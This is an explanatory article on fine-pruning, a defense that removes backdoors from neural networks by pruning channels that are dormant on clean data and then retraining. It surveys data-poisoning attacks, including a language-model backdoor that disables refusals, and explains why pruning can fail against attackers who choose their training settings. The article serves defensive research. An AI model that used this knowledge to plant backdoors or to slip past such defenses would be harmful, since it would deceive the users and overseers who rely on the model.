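# Fine-pruning as a defense against backdoors in neural networks

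## Backdoored classifiers and what the defender has

A face classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and outputs the name of the person in it. An attacker can produce one that identifies people correctly in ordinary photographs but outputs the same name for anyone who wears a certain pair of sunglasses. This hidden behavior is called a backdoor, and the sunglasses are its trigger. Fine-pruning is a method for disabling a backdoor when the defender does not know the trigger. The defender runs clean data (correctly labeled inputs without the trigger) through the network, removes the parts that respond least, and then briefly retrains the rest on clean data.

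Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the method in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) and tested it on a face classifier of this kind, which labeled Mark Wahlberg as A.J. Cook in a photograph of him wearing the sunglasses. They also tested it on a speech recognizer and a traffic-sign detector.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sunglasses attack. It assumes a weak attacker who can slip a few images into the training set but has not seen the rest of the set and does not know the network's design. One dishonest member of a data-collection team could carry it out. The attacker pastes the sunglasses onto photographs of various people, labels each picture with the target person's name, and adds the pictures to the training data. In the experiments, after training on a set of about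 600,000 images that included 57 such pictures, the network gave the target's name to around 90% of test faces with the glasses pasted on.

So few examples are enough because the trigger is easy to learn. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that it is also the only link between a poisoned picture and its label, because the face does not match the label. The network therefore comes to rely on the trigger for these pictures, and the association carries over to faces that were never in the training set.

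Real sunglasses worked less consistently than pasted ones. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles each, and found that the attacker had to put some real photographs into the training set alongside the edited ones. They always tested on a person who did not appear in the poisoned photographs. With 40 poisoned images, every test photograph of two of the five people triggered the backdoor, but some photographs of the other three still failed after 200. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) later found that everyday objects make effective triggers in three common face-recognition networks, although earrings failed.

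An attacker who controls the training has much more freedom. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays an outside service to train a network. The service can poison the data, change training settings, or set the network's parameters by hand. People who download a model and adapt it to their own task run a similar risk. Gu and colleagues put a backdoor into a detector for US traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger.

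An attacker can also add a backdoor to a network that is already trained. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, did this without access to the original training data.

### Why a test on clean data does not reveal it

Buyers usually check a purchased model by measuring its accuracy on data that the seller has not seen. This check does not detect a backdoor because the test data do not contain the trigger. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) explain in *Neural Trojans* that the buyer can draw test inputs only from the distribution of legitimate inputs, while the attacker takes the trigger from another distribution that the buyer does not know.

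The measured differences in accuracy on clean images are tiny. Chen and colleagues' face classifier scored 97.83% on clean test images when trained without the poisoned sunglasses pictures and between 97.50% and 98.00% when trained with them, so some poisoned models did slightly better. Gu and colleagues built 90 backdoored digit recognizers, one for each pair of true digit and false digit. Their error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the network without a backdoor, and some were slightly below it. On images with the trigger, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time.

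A tester is unlikely to find the backdoor by trying on a few pairs of sunglasses. When Chen and colleagues used different glasses from the ones in the poisoned pictures, they never triggered the backdoor. An odd mistake during testing is also weak evidence, since networks without backdoors make mistakes too.

A defender can inspect the training data only if they have it, and even then the poisoned examples can be hard to find. Chen and colleagues tried a simple filter that discards the 5% of training images farthest from the average image. It removed none of the poisoned images in either of the two attacks they tested it on.

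### The threat model of 2018

A threat model lists what each side can do and knows. In the one Liu and colleagues adopted for fine-pruning, a user has a training set and has chosen the network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. She sends both to an outside trainer, who returns the trained parameters. She keeps a validation set that the trainer never sees, and uses the model if its accuracy on that set reaches a threshold, such as one written into the service contract.

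The attacker trains the model and wants it to misbehave on inputs with the trigger while scoring well enough on the validation set for the user to accept it. The attacker may add any number of poisoned examples, alter the clean ones, adjust any setting of the training procedure, or set the parameters directly, but cannot change the architecture, because the user specified it and would notice.

Liu and colleagues chose this strong attacker deliberately, because a defense that withstands a powerful attacker should also withstand a weaker one with the same aim. An attack, by contrast, is more alarming when the attacker needs little, so Chen and colleagues gave theirs almost nothing to work with.

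The user has every parameter of the network, so she can inspect its internal values, delete parts of it and train it further. She also has clean data. But she does not know the trigger or the target class, or even whether the network has a backdoor.

The data the user believes are clean may also be poisoned. If she outsourced the training, her original data are safe, because the attacker worked on a copy. But if the poison came in through her own data collection, the original is contaminated too, and she needs a separate set of examples that she has reason to trust. Someone who downloaded a finished model may have only a small dataset of any kind. The threat model also assumes that the user can do a little training but wants to avoid training from scratch, which was why she hired the trainer.

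### The parts of a network that the method uses

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, whose output is called an activation. The last layer produces one probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

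In the networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the simple function is mostly the ReLU (rectified linear unit). It outputs zero if its input is negative and leaves a positive input unchanged, so −1.3 becomes 0 and 2.1 stays 2.1. Part of a network can therefore output only zeros for some inputs and be active for others.

Image classifiers mainly consist of convolutional layers. Each layer contains filters, which are small blocks of weights. The layer slides each filter across its input and computes one activation at each position. The resulting grid of numbers, called a channel, shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. A layer with 256 filters therefore has 256 channels. Liu and colleagues call removing a whole channel "pruning a neuron", but "channel" is the clearer word. A channel is dormant if its average activation on clean data is zero or close to it. Fine-pruning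 removes dormant channels from the last convolutional layer because the backdoor is expected to depend on some of them.

Training sets the weights. It starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

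new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.50 whose gradient is 0.2 becomes 0.48. A weight whose gradient is zero does not change, no matter how long training runs, which is important for the retraining half of the method.

### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and poisoning rate

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

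The attack success rate (ASR) of a targeted backdoor is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. If 900 out of 1,000 photographs with the sunglasses are classified as the target person, the ASR is 90%. Photographs of the target person are best excluded, because a clean model would also classify them as that person. Including them hardly changes the ASR when the test covers 1,283 people, as in the face experiments, but with ten classes of equal size it could give a perfectly accurate clean model an ASR of 10%. An untargeted backdoor, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, needs a different formula.

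Anyone with labeled clean data can measure clean accuracy, but measuring the attack success rate (ASR) requires the trigger. Researchers who report a fall in ASR have the trigger because they planted the backdoor themselves. The user in the threat model doesn't have the trigger, so they can't measure the ASR before or after the repair.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that carries the trigger. For their speech experiment, Liu and colleagues added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones, a rate of about 9% (300 of 3,300). Some papers divide by the number of clean examples instead, which would give 10%. The rate for the 57 sunglasses pictures is about 0.01%.

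A backdoor attack can succeed even at a low poisoning rate. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. At least in that setting, the number of poisoned examples predicts the attack's success better than their share of the training data.

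### Where the method came from, and what it leaves undone

Research on backdoors in deep networks grew rapidly in 2017. *BadNets* appeared in August, *Neural Trojans* in October and the sunglasses attack in December. In 2018, Liu and colleagues applied pruning, an established way to reduce the computation that networks need, to security. They called their defense fine-pruning, a name already in use for a way of compressing networks.

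The fine-pruning paper calls its method the first effective defense against backdoors in deep networks, but "one of the first" is safer, because Liu, Xie and Srivastava had already tried further training on legitimate data. They reported that the share of triggers that worked fell from over 99% to under 6%, while accuracy on legitimate inputs fell from 98% to 96%. Their experiment used small images of handwritten digits, a task the fine-pruning paper describes as too easy to represent real computer vision. That is a reasonable objection to how far the earlier result generalizes, but the idea of retraining a backdoor away still predates fine-pruning.

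Fine-pruning repairs a model but does not detect whether it has a backdoor. Goldblum and colleagues treat detection and repair as separate kinds of defense, and put fine-pruning among the repairs that need no knowledge of the trigger. Among detection methods, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) looks for poisoned examples in the training set. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, try to determine whether a face-recognition network has a backdoor and which accessory triggers it. In their test on a compromised network, the true trigger was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

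The taxonomy of attacks and defenses from the US standards institute NIST (2025) presents repair as a step to take after a detector has found a backdoor. The user in the 2018 threat model has no detector, so she would have to apply fine-pruning to every model she gets back from an outside trainer. This slightly alters a model that has no backdoor and may remove the backdoor from one that does, but accuracy on clean inputs can look the same in both cases.

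## Why a backdoor might sit in neurons that clean inputs leave silent

Fine-pruning can work only if the backdoor depends on some of the dormant channels. Without the trigger, the defender cannot check this on her own model, so she has to rely on a general argument about how networks store a backdoor, which Liu and colleagues took partly from the BadNets work. It has four steps:

1. A backdoored network gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs and is about as accurate on clean inputs as an honestly trained network. Researchers have observed this many times.
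2. The network therefore had spare capacity, since it learned something extra without giving up any of its main task. This is an inference, and a safe one.
3. The extra behavior occupies channels that the main task does not use, so these channels are dormant on clean data. Spare capacity does not guarantee this. Researchers have observed it in some networks and not in others.
4. Removing the dormant channels disables the backdoor and costs the main task little. This is a prediction, which an experimenter who has the trigger can test.

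That removing silent channels has little effect on clean inputs almost follows from arithmetic. If a channel outputs only zeros for a clean image, it adds nothing to the next layer's weighted sums, so deleting it does not change the network's answer for that image. Deleting a channel whose average output is merely low is less safe. A channel that averages 0.01 over 1,000 images may output 10 for one image and zero for the other 999, and deleting it could change the answer for that one.

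The assumption that a backdoor has its own channels is open to doubt, though Gu and colleagues describe a hypothetical design that makes it plausible. An attacker who could design the network freely would add a second network that detects only the trigger, and a final layer that replaces the normal answer when the trigger is present. Deleting the second network would remove the backdoor and leave the rest intact. But the user has fixed the architecture, so the attacker has to fit the trigger detector into the existing layers by finding suitable weights. High attack success rates prove that this is possible, but they don't show whether the detector has channels to itself.

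### Activation maps from 2017 and 2018

Gu and colleagues looked for trigger detectors inside their own backdoored networks. One was a digit recognizer that added one to the digit whenever a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, appeared in the bottom right corner. When the researchers displayed the weights of the 16 filters in its first convolutional layer as images, some filters appeared to be dedicated to the trigger.

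They found no such filters in the first layer of their traffic-sign network. They attribute this to signs and stickers appearing at many sizes and angles, which may lead the network to build its detector up over several layers, from edges and patches of color to whole shapes. So they examined conv5, the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, and took the difference between its average activations on clean images and on triggered images. Three groups of channels were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the others.

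A map like this shows which channels respond to the trigger, but other parts of the network might still cause the wrong answers. In a later experiment that comes close to testing this, the researchers multiplied the incoming weights of the three groups by a factor k, then retrained the final layers on Swedish signs as before. If the groups cause the wrong answers, a larger k should make the trigger produce more of them.

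| k | Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 49.7% | 71.3% |
| 20 | 45.1% | 68.3% |
| 50 | 34.3% | 62.4% |
| 100 | 30.8% | 59.4% |

Accuracy on triggered signs fell twice as much as accuracy on clean signs, so these channels help cause the errors. The fall on clean signs could mean that the channels were not completely silent on clean Swedish signs, but larger incoming weights can also activate a silent channel. If the weighted inputs add up to 0.2 and the bias is −0.5, the total is negative and the ReLU outputs zero. With k = 10, the weighted inputs add up to 2.0 and the output becomes 1.5.

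Liu and colleagues repeated the sunglasses attack and a speech attack and report the same separation in both. Their map of the face network's last convolutional layer shows channels that are clearly active on faces with the sunglasses and dormant on faces without them. They also tested the idea more directly by removing channels. In the face, speech and traffic-sign networks, the attack success rate dropped sharply once they had removed enough dormant channels, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. Many dormant channels, including the first ones removed, responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so dormancy alone does not show that a channel is part of the backdoor.

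### The same sunglasses, trained with other settings

The most damaging counterexample is in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020), which came from the same university as the two earlier papers. Siddharth Garg co-wrote all three. Veldanda and Garg point out that the 2018 evidence came from networks trained with a single set of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They tried other learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples used in each gradient step), starting weights, image preprocessing methods, and optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes).

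Veldanda and Garg found that the separation between backdoor and clean neurons had disappeared in one face network with the sunglasses backdoor. They plotted the average activation of each channel in the last pooling layer, which condenses the output of the convolutional layer before it. The channels that responded to the sunglasses also responded to ordinary faces, and pruning failed to remove the backdoor.

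This single plot of one network shows that a sunglasses backdoor does not have to settle in dormant channels. It does not show how often one does, and the paper does not identify which setting made the difference. The result is still a problem for a defender in the 2018 threat model, where the attacker controls all of these settings. The attacker could train several networks and deliver one in which the channels overlap, or could get such a network by luck without knowing about fine-pruning. Either takes less skill than the pruning-aware attack, in which Liu and colleagues deliberately forced the clean and backdoor behavior into the same channels.

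### Mixed neurons in an intrusion detector

In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) studied a network that labels internet connections as malicious or harmless. It has five fully connected layers of 512 neurons each. The network has no convolutional channels, so "neuron" here means a single unit.

The trigger uses the time-to-live value, a counter in every data packet that stops lost packets from circulating forever. The counter is normally the same for all packets of a connection. The attacker changes it by one in the first packet, and the neural network then labels a malicious connection as harmless at least 99.8% of the time.

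Bachl and colleagues pruned the least active neurons in all layers, in the last layer only, and in the first layer only. The backdoor survived every time, and accuracy on normal data fell if they removed too many neurons. They then looked for an innocent reason for the failure:

- They ranked neurons by how often they fired, ignoring how strongly.
- They examined dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons and so might spread the backdoor over many of them.
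- They reversed the backdoor so that harmless traffic looked malicious, because the data contained far fewer attacks than normal connections.

None of this removed the backdoor either.

Finally, they computed the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the trigger. They found many values that were not close to 0 or 1, and the neurons pruned first did not have the highest correlations. If the network were split into backdoor neurons and ordinary neurons, the values would be close to 1 or 0, and pruning would remove the neurons with high values first.

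The researchers conclude that most neurons serve both the normal task and the backdoor. The correlations alone cannot establish this, because a neuron that fires only for triggered connections would also get an intermediate value if it missed some of them or fired with varying strength. The order of removal is better evidence, since it means that the neurons most closely tied to the trigger were not the ones least active on clean inputs.

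### Filters that serve the backdoor without being dormant

Activity is an indirect sign of what a channel does. Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, measured the effect of removing each filter from a backdoored ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. They set one filter's weights to zero and computed two differences:

clean loss change = loss on clean images without the filter − loss on clean images with it

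backdoor loss change = loss on triggered images without the filter − loss on triggered images with it

For triggered images, the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the attacker's labels. A filter therefore helps the main task if removing it raises the loss on clean images, and helps the backdoor if removing it raises the loss on triggered images.

Some filters had positive values for both the backdoor and the main task, so removing them weakens both. Others helped only the backdoor, which is the kind of separation the 2018 argument predicts. But in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored ResNet-18, fine-pruning removed 88 dormant channels, and none of them was among the potential backdoor channels. Two other methods, which do not select channels by their activity on clean inputs, removed 33 channels each, including some of the potential backdoor channels.

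A backdoor can therefore have its own channels without those channels being silent on clean images. A channel may contribute nothing to correct answers and still fire on clean images, because the later layers make little use of its output. In this network, some channels served only the backdoor, but pruning the channels least active on clean images missed them.

If two filters both carry the trigger's signal, removing either one may change little, so a method that removes filters one at a time will underrate both. Li and colleagues note that the effects of removing several filters do not simply add up.

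### Spiking networks and language models

Unlike a neuron in an ordinary network, a neuron in a spiking network adds up its inputs over time and emits a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into spiking networks that process recordings from cameras that report each change in brightness as a timed event. The trigger changes only the timing of the events, for example by packing them all into a short burst. The attacker poisons only examples that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct.

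The researchers tested a convolutional and a transformer design on each of three datasets. For each of the six combinations, they ranked the neurons in the last spiking layer before the output by firing rate on 2,000 clean examples. They removed the least active neurons first, about 1% of the layer at a time, and stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points. They did not fine-tune the networks afterwards.

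The attack success rate did not change in three cells. In the others it fell by 0.12, 0.25 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard errors of 0.11, 0.14 and 0.27 over three training runs, so even these falls may be mostly noise. Neurons that never fire on clean data come first in the ranking, and removing them does not lower accuracy, so pruning must have removed them all before accuracy dropped. In the three unchanged cells, the backdoor still worked as well without them.

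Riaño and colleagues argue that poison with correct labels doesn't alter the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use. They did not measure which neurons the trigger activates. Their reasoning would also apply to the attack by Gu and colleagues, who poisoned only training data too, yet that traffic-sign network did develop separate channels for the trigger.

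In language models, whether a backdoor has its own components seems to depend on what it does. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports tests in which researchers removed attention heads (the components that move information between words) and whole layers. A backdoor that made models stop refusing harmful requests broke down faster than the models' general ability, as expected if it had its own components. For another backdoor, which changed the sentiment of the models' answers, removing half of the structure cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. Measured against the 0.25 expected from guessing on a four-option exam, the models lost a little over 40% of their ability, and the backdoor lost about the same share of its success.

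*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines triggers that make a model switch to another language, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Some of the attention heads that carry the trigger also process ordinary French and German. A backdoor that reuses components with a related function has less need for components that are idle on clean inputs.

### How a backdoor can work through busy channels

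Liu and colleagues describe two ways a backdoor could work without dormant channels. One relies on how strongly a channel fires. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, so the same channel can respond weakly to clean inputs and very strongly to the trigger. Suppose a channel averages 1 on ordinary faces and 8 on faces with the sunglasses, and the output layer adds half of this value to the target person's score. An ordinary face adds 0.5, which rarely changes the network's answer, while a face with the sunglasses adds 4, which may be enough to make the network choose the target. A defender who ranks channels by clean activity could not tell this channel from an ordinary working one.

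Measurements fit this account. *UNIT* (2024) compares the activations of selected backdoor neurons on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs. The trigger produced much higher activations in backdoored models, but the same kind of pattern made no visible difference in a model without a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that a trigger shifts a layer's activations in a similar direction regardless of the image. Such a shift can consist of small changes in many channels, all of which may also be active on clean data.

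A simple mathematical model leads to a similar result. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyze a classifier for two classes with a single nonlinear neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

Here x is the input, and the sign of f(x) gives the class. The first term is a weighted sum. The squared term depends on how far x extends in the direction u, and β sets its weight. The best value of β is zero when the training data are clean and nonzero when they are poisoned, so poisoning adds a trigger detector to the model.

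But the detector still responds to clean inputs. If a trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes and u points in the trigger's direction, u·x varies around zero on clean inputs with a variance of 1, so its square averages 1. If the trigger shifts u·x by 5, the square averages 26. The detector works because 26 is much larger than 1, so the clean value doesn't have to be zero.

In the same model, a backdoor can exist without a detector. If β is fixed at zero, the poisoned examples shift the ordinary weights w instead. This is harder for the attacker. If the poisoned share of the attacked class falls to a ten-thousandth of what it was, the trigger must become 100 times as strong without a detector but only 10 times as strong with one. This difference is some reason to expect detectors in networks that learn their own features. Because the model has only one nonlinear neuron,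 it cannot predict how a deep network would divide the detector among its channels.

The other way is suppression, in which the trigger switches off channels that clean inputs use. Suppose one busy channel gives the correct person a score of 4, and the target person has a score of 3. If the sunglasses push that channel's input below zero, the ReLU outputs zero and the network picks the target. No channel has become more active, so removing every dormant channel would leave the effect in place. Suppression suits an untargeted backdoor best, because the trigger only has to remove the evidence for the right answer. In a targeted backdoor, the chosen class must also outscore all the others. Liu and colleagues raise suppression as a possibility but do not measure it.

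### What the argument needs in order to hold

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define spare capacity exactly for two-class problems. Their "memorization capacity" is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which a classifier could give any labels while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. They prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if this number is at least one for the sets that the available triggers produce. Within their framework, a successful backdoor therefore implies spare capacity, but spare capacity does not by itself imply separate channels.

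But one of their examples is a linear classifier, which has no hidden channels. It has spare capacity whenever the clean data leave some direction of the input space unused. Suppose every clean input (a, b) consists of two equal numbers, such as (3, 3) or (−3, −3), and the correct class is the sign of their sum. The classifier −4a + 6b then gives the same scores as a + b on all clean inputs, for instance 6 for (3, 3). A trigger that adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second turns (3, 3) into (4, 2). On this input, a + b still outputs 6, while −4a + 6b outputs −4 and gets the class wrong.

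In this example, both numbers are active on every clean input, so a defender looking for a dormant one finds nothing to remove. The unused capacity is the difference between them. Similarly, clean images can activate every channel in a convolutional layer but only in certain combinations, and a trigger can then produce a combination that clean images never do.

Pruning alone works only if the backdoor depends on channels in the pruned layer that stay at or near zero on clean data. The remaining channels must also be unable to carry the trigger's signal on their own, or the backdoor will survive pruning. And the defender's clean data must be varied enough to activate the channels the main task needs, because a channel used only for a rare class looks dormant if the sample lacks that class.

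The defender can deal with the last of these conditions by collecting better data, but she cannot check the other two without the trigger.

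## Ranking channels and deciding how many to prune

A defender without the trigger can still measure how strongly each channel responds to clean data and how accurate the network is on clean data. In fine-pruning, the first measurement sets the order in which she removes channels, and the second tells her when to stop. Liu and colleagues applied the procedure to the last convolutional layer only:

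1. Set a floor for clean accuracy, for example 4 percentage points below the accuracy of the network as it arrived.
2. Run the clean inputs through the network and record the layer's outputs after the ReLU.
3. Compute the mean activation of each channel.
4. Sort the channels from the lowest mean to the highest.
5. Remove the channel with the lowest mean among those that remain.
6. Measure clean accuracy again. If it is at or above the floor, go back to step 5. If it is below the floor, put the last channel back and stop.

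The formula for step 3 is

a(c) = (1 / (N × H × W)) × Σ ReLU(z(i, c, h, w))

Here z(i, c, h, w) is the output of filter c for clean input i at row h and column w, before the ReLU. The sum runs over all N inputs and all H × W positions. If a channel with four positions outputs 0, 0, 1 and 3 for one image and only zeros for another, its mean is 4/8 = 0.5.

The defender needs to rank a layer's channels only once, because they all take their input from the previous layer and removing one doesn't change the activations of the others. If she prunes several layers, removing a channel from an earlier layer changes the input to later ones, so she has to recompute the mean activations of their channels.

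Restoring the last pruned channel in step 6 is an interpretation. Liu and colleagues write only that pruning ends when accuracy drops below the threshold. They don't specify whether the defender keeps the last network above the threshold or the first one below it.

### The three phases of pruning

Liu and colleagues observed that pruning goes through roughly three phases. At first the defender removes channels that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, with no measurable effect. Then she removes channels that only the trigger activates, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally she starts to remove channels that the main task uses, and she stops when clean accuracy drops.

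The opening phase was long in the 2018 networks. The ASR dropped sharply only after the researchers had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's channels, which would be 174 to 210 out of 256.

The unused channels are pruned first if their mean activation on clean inputs is exactly zero and the trigger's channels respond faintly to those inputs. If some of the trigger's channels also have a mean of exactly zero, they tie with the unused ones, so their order is arbitrary and the first two phases overlap. This is harmless because the defender removes all of these channels anyway.

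The defender can't tell which phase of pruning she is in. Clean accuracy stays flat while she removes the unused channels and then the trigger's channels, and it changes only when she begins to damage the main task. As Liu and colleagues note, a defender who doesn't know the backdoor cannot determine when the attack success rate falls. She therefore prunes until clean accuracy drops and has to assume that she has already removed the trigger's channels.

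### An example with ten channels

Suppose the last convolutional layer has ten channels, numbered in increasing order of mean activation on clean inputs: 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.6. The network's clean accuracy starts at 96.0%, and the defender sets the floor 4 points lower, at 92.0%.

For example, one backdoor might work through channels 4 and 5, which barely activate on clean inputs. Another might work through channel 8, which activates moderately on clean inputs and very strongly on the trigger. All the figures are invented.

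| Channels removed | Mean activation of the last one removed | Clean accuracy | ASR if the trigger drives channels 4 and 5 | ASR if the trigger drives channel 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 95.9% | 62% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 95.8% | 1% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 94.9% | 1% | 100% |
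| 7 | 0.5 | 93.2% | 1% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 89.5% | 2% | 2% |

Removing channel 8 takes clean accuracy below the floor, so the defender puts the channel back and keeps the network with seven channels removed. This lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points from the start. If the trigger drives channels 4 and 5, the backdoor is gone, but removing five channels would have been enough and would have lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. If the trigger drives channel 8, the backdoor works as well as it did before pruning.

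The defender sees only the accuracy column, which is the same in both cases, so she cannot tell from the procedure when the backdoor is gone or whether the network ever had one.

A different floor changes the outcome, but she has no way of choosing the right one:

- If she accepts no loss at all, she stops after three removals, and both backdoors survive.
- With a 1-point floor she stops after five, which is ideal for the backdoor in channels 4 and 5 and useless against the one in channel 8.
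- To remove channel 8 she has to accept a loss of at least 6.5 points.

The 2018 rule can also be read as keeping the first network whose accuracy falls below the floor. That would have meant pruning channel 8 as well, and fine-tuning would then have to recover 6.5 points of accuracy instead of 2.8.

### Choosing the accuracy floor

Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, which cut the ASR by well over half in all three of their networks. They don't say whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy, but at accuracies of 85% to 99% the two differ by at most 0.6 points. More importantly, they reported this threshold after seeing the ASR curves for those three networks, so a user with another network has no particular reason to expect it to work.

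Many users will encounter fine-pruning in a later implementation. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides shared code and settings for comparing backdoor attacks and defenses. The *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* lists its defaults for fine-pruning, which differ from the original method in several ways.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | The user's validation set | 5% of the training data |
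| Ranking | Mean activation on clean inputs | Mean activation on clean inputs |
| Allowed loss of clean accuracy | 4% | 10% of the original accuracy |
| Channels removed per step | One | A share that the user sets |

The benchmark's allowance is more than twice as large. An ordinary PreAct-ResNet18, a common image classifier, scores 93.90% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. A relative loss of 10% allows its accuracy to fall by 9.4 points, to 84.5%. In the ten-channel example, the same rule would set the minimum accuracy at 86.4%, so the defender would also prune channel 8, which would remove the backdoor. Lowering the minimum removes more backdoors, but it also leaves more damage for fine-tuning to repair.

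Wu and colleagues used the settings that the original papers recommended. When a paper recommended none, they searched for values that reproduced its published clean accuracy and ASR. This search requires the trigger, so a defender could not have found the resulting defaults on her own.

The online documentation for BackdoorBench's fine-pruning code, *defense.fp*, gives a different final step, which is to save the model with the greatest difference between clean accuracy and ASR. In the ten-channel example, this would mean removing five channels for one backdoor and eight for the other, the best choice in both cases. But the rule uses the ASR columns, which a real defender doesn't have. The supplement says that the allowed loss of accuracy determines the number of channels removed, and doesn't mention the ASR. Anyone who uses this code, or relies on scores from it, should check which rule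 their version follows. Scores from a rule that uses the ASR show the best that pruning could do if the defender happened to stop at the right point.

### What it costs to choose without seeing the ASR

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured how much this matters for a related defense in the same benchmark, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). ANP removes the neurons whose disturbance most easily causes errors, so its ranking differs from fine-pruning's, but it also requires a decision about when to stop. The benchmark's ANP code tries a series of pruning levels and keeps the one with the lowest ASR on the test set, provided clean accuracy stays within 10% of its original value. Xu and colleagues flag this use of the ASR for ANP but not for fine-pruning, which partly supports the supplement's account of the fine-pruning code.

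They went back to the saved results and applied a rule that a defender could follow: prune as much as the accuracy allowance permits. On backdoored models, the two rules gave the same pruning level in 97 of 110 runs. For each of the nine attacks they list, both rules reduced the ASR to 5% or less in the same number of runs. So with a generous allowance, these defenders would have lost little protection by not seeing the ASR.

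When a model has no effective backdoor, the defender's rule can lower clean accuracy more than the rule that uses the attack success rate (ASR). The researchers tested this on clean twins, models made by the same recipe but with at most ten poisoned images, too few for the backdoor to work. The two rules agreed in only 35 of 110 runs on these twins. With almost no attack to remove, the rule that uses the ASR often barely prunes, while the defender's rule prunes to the limit. For the simplest attack, which pastes a small patch onto images, the twins lost an average of 6.44 points of clean accuracy under the defender's rule and 2.49 under the other. A user who applies the defender's rule to every model she receives would therefore lose more accuracy on the harmless ones.

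A tight allowance fails in the opposite way. In separate experiments with their own code, Xu and colleagues gave ANP an allowance of two points, and it removed the backdoor in 3 of 14 runs and left an average ASR of 51%. The two sets of experiments differ in more than the allowance, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect, but the result is consistent with the ten-channel example.

The defender's rule in this comparison also differs slightly from step 6. In step 6, the defender stops the first time accuracy falls below the floor, while Xu and colleagues looked for the heaviest pruning that still kept accuracy at or above it. The results can differ because accuracy doesn't always fall steadily, and one removal may take it just below the floor before the next brings it back up. Their rule removes at least as many channels, but the defender has to keep testing after accuracy first drops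 below the floor.

### Removing a fixed share instead

Some researchers remove a fixed share of the channels instead of setting an accuracy floor. Xu and colleagues used 20%, 30% and 40% in their main fine-pruning tests. Removing the same share from every network makes it easier to compare a backdoored model with its clean counterpart, and accuracy doesn't have to be tested after each step.

But the right share to prune depends on how many unused channels the layer has. In the 2018 networks, the attack success rate fell only after at least 68% of the channels were pruned, so pruning 40% would have left those backdoors almost untouched until fine-tuning. In the ten-channel example, pruning 30% removes only the three unused channels.

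Pruning a fixed share of channels can also remove too many. Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the channels in the feed-forward layers of clean Qwen and Llama language models and then fine-tuned them. The models lost 12.4 and 13.0 points on the MMLU exam. At 40%, they lost about 24 points each.

An accuracy floor adapts to each network, which is a good reason to prefer it when repairing one particular model.

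### Which layer to prune

Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer of each network, which was the third in their face network and the fifth in their speech and traffic-sign networks. They reason that later layers sparsely encode the features from earlier layers, so removing a channel there affects the network's behavior more. Another reason to prune a late layer is that Gu and colleagues found channels dedicated to the traffic-sign trigger in the last convolutional layer but not in the first.

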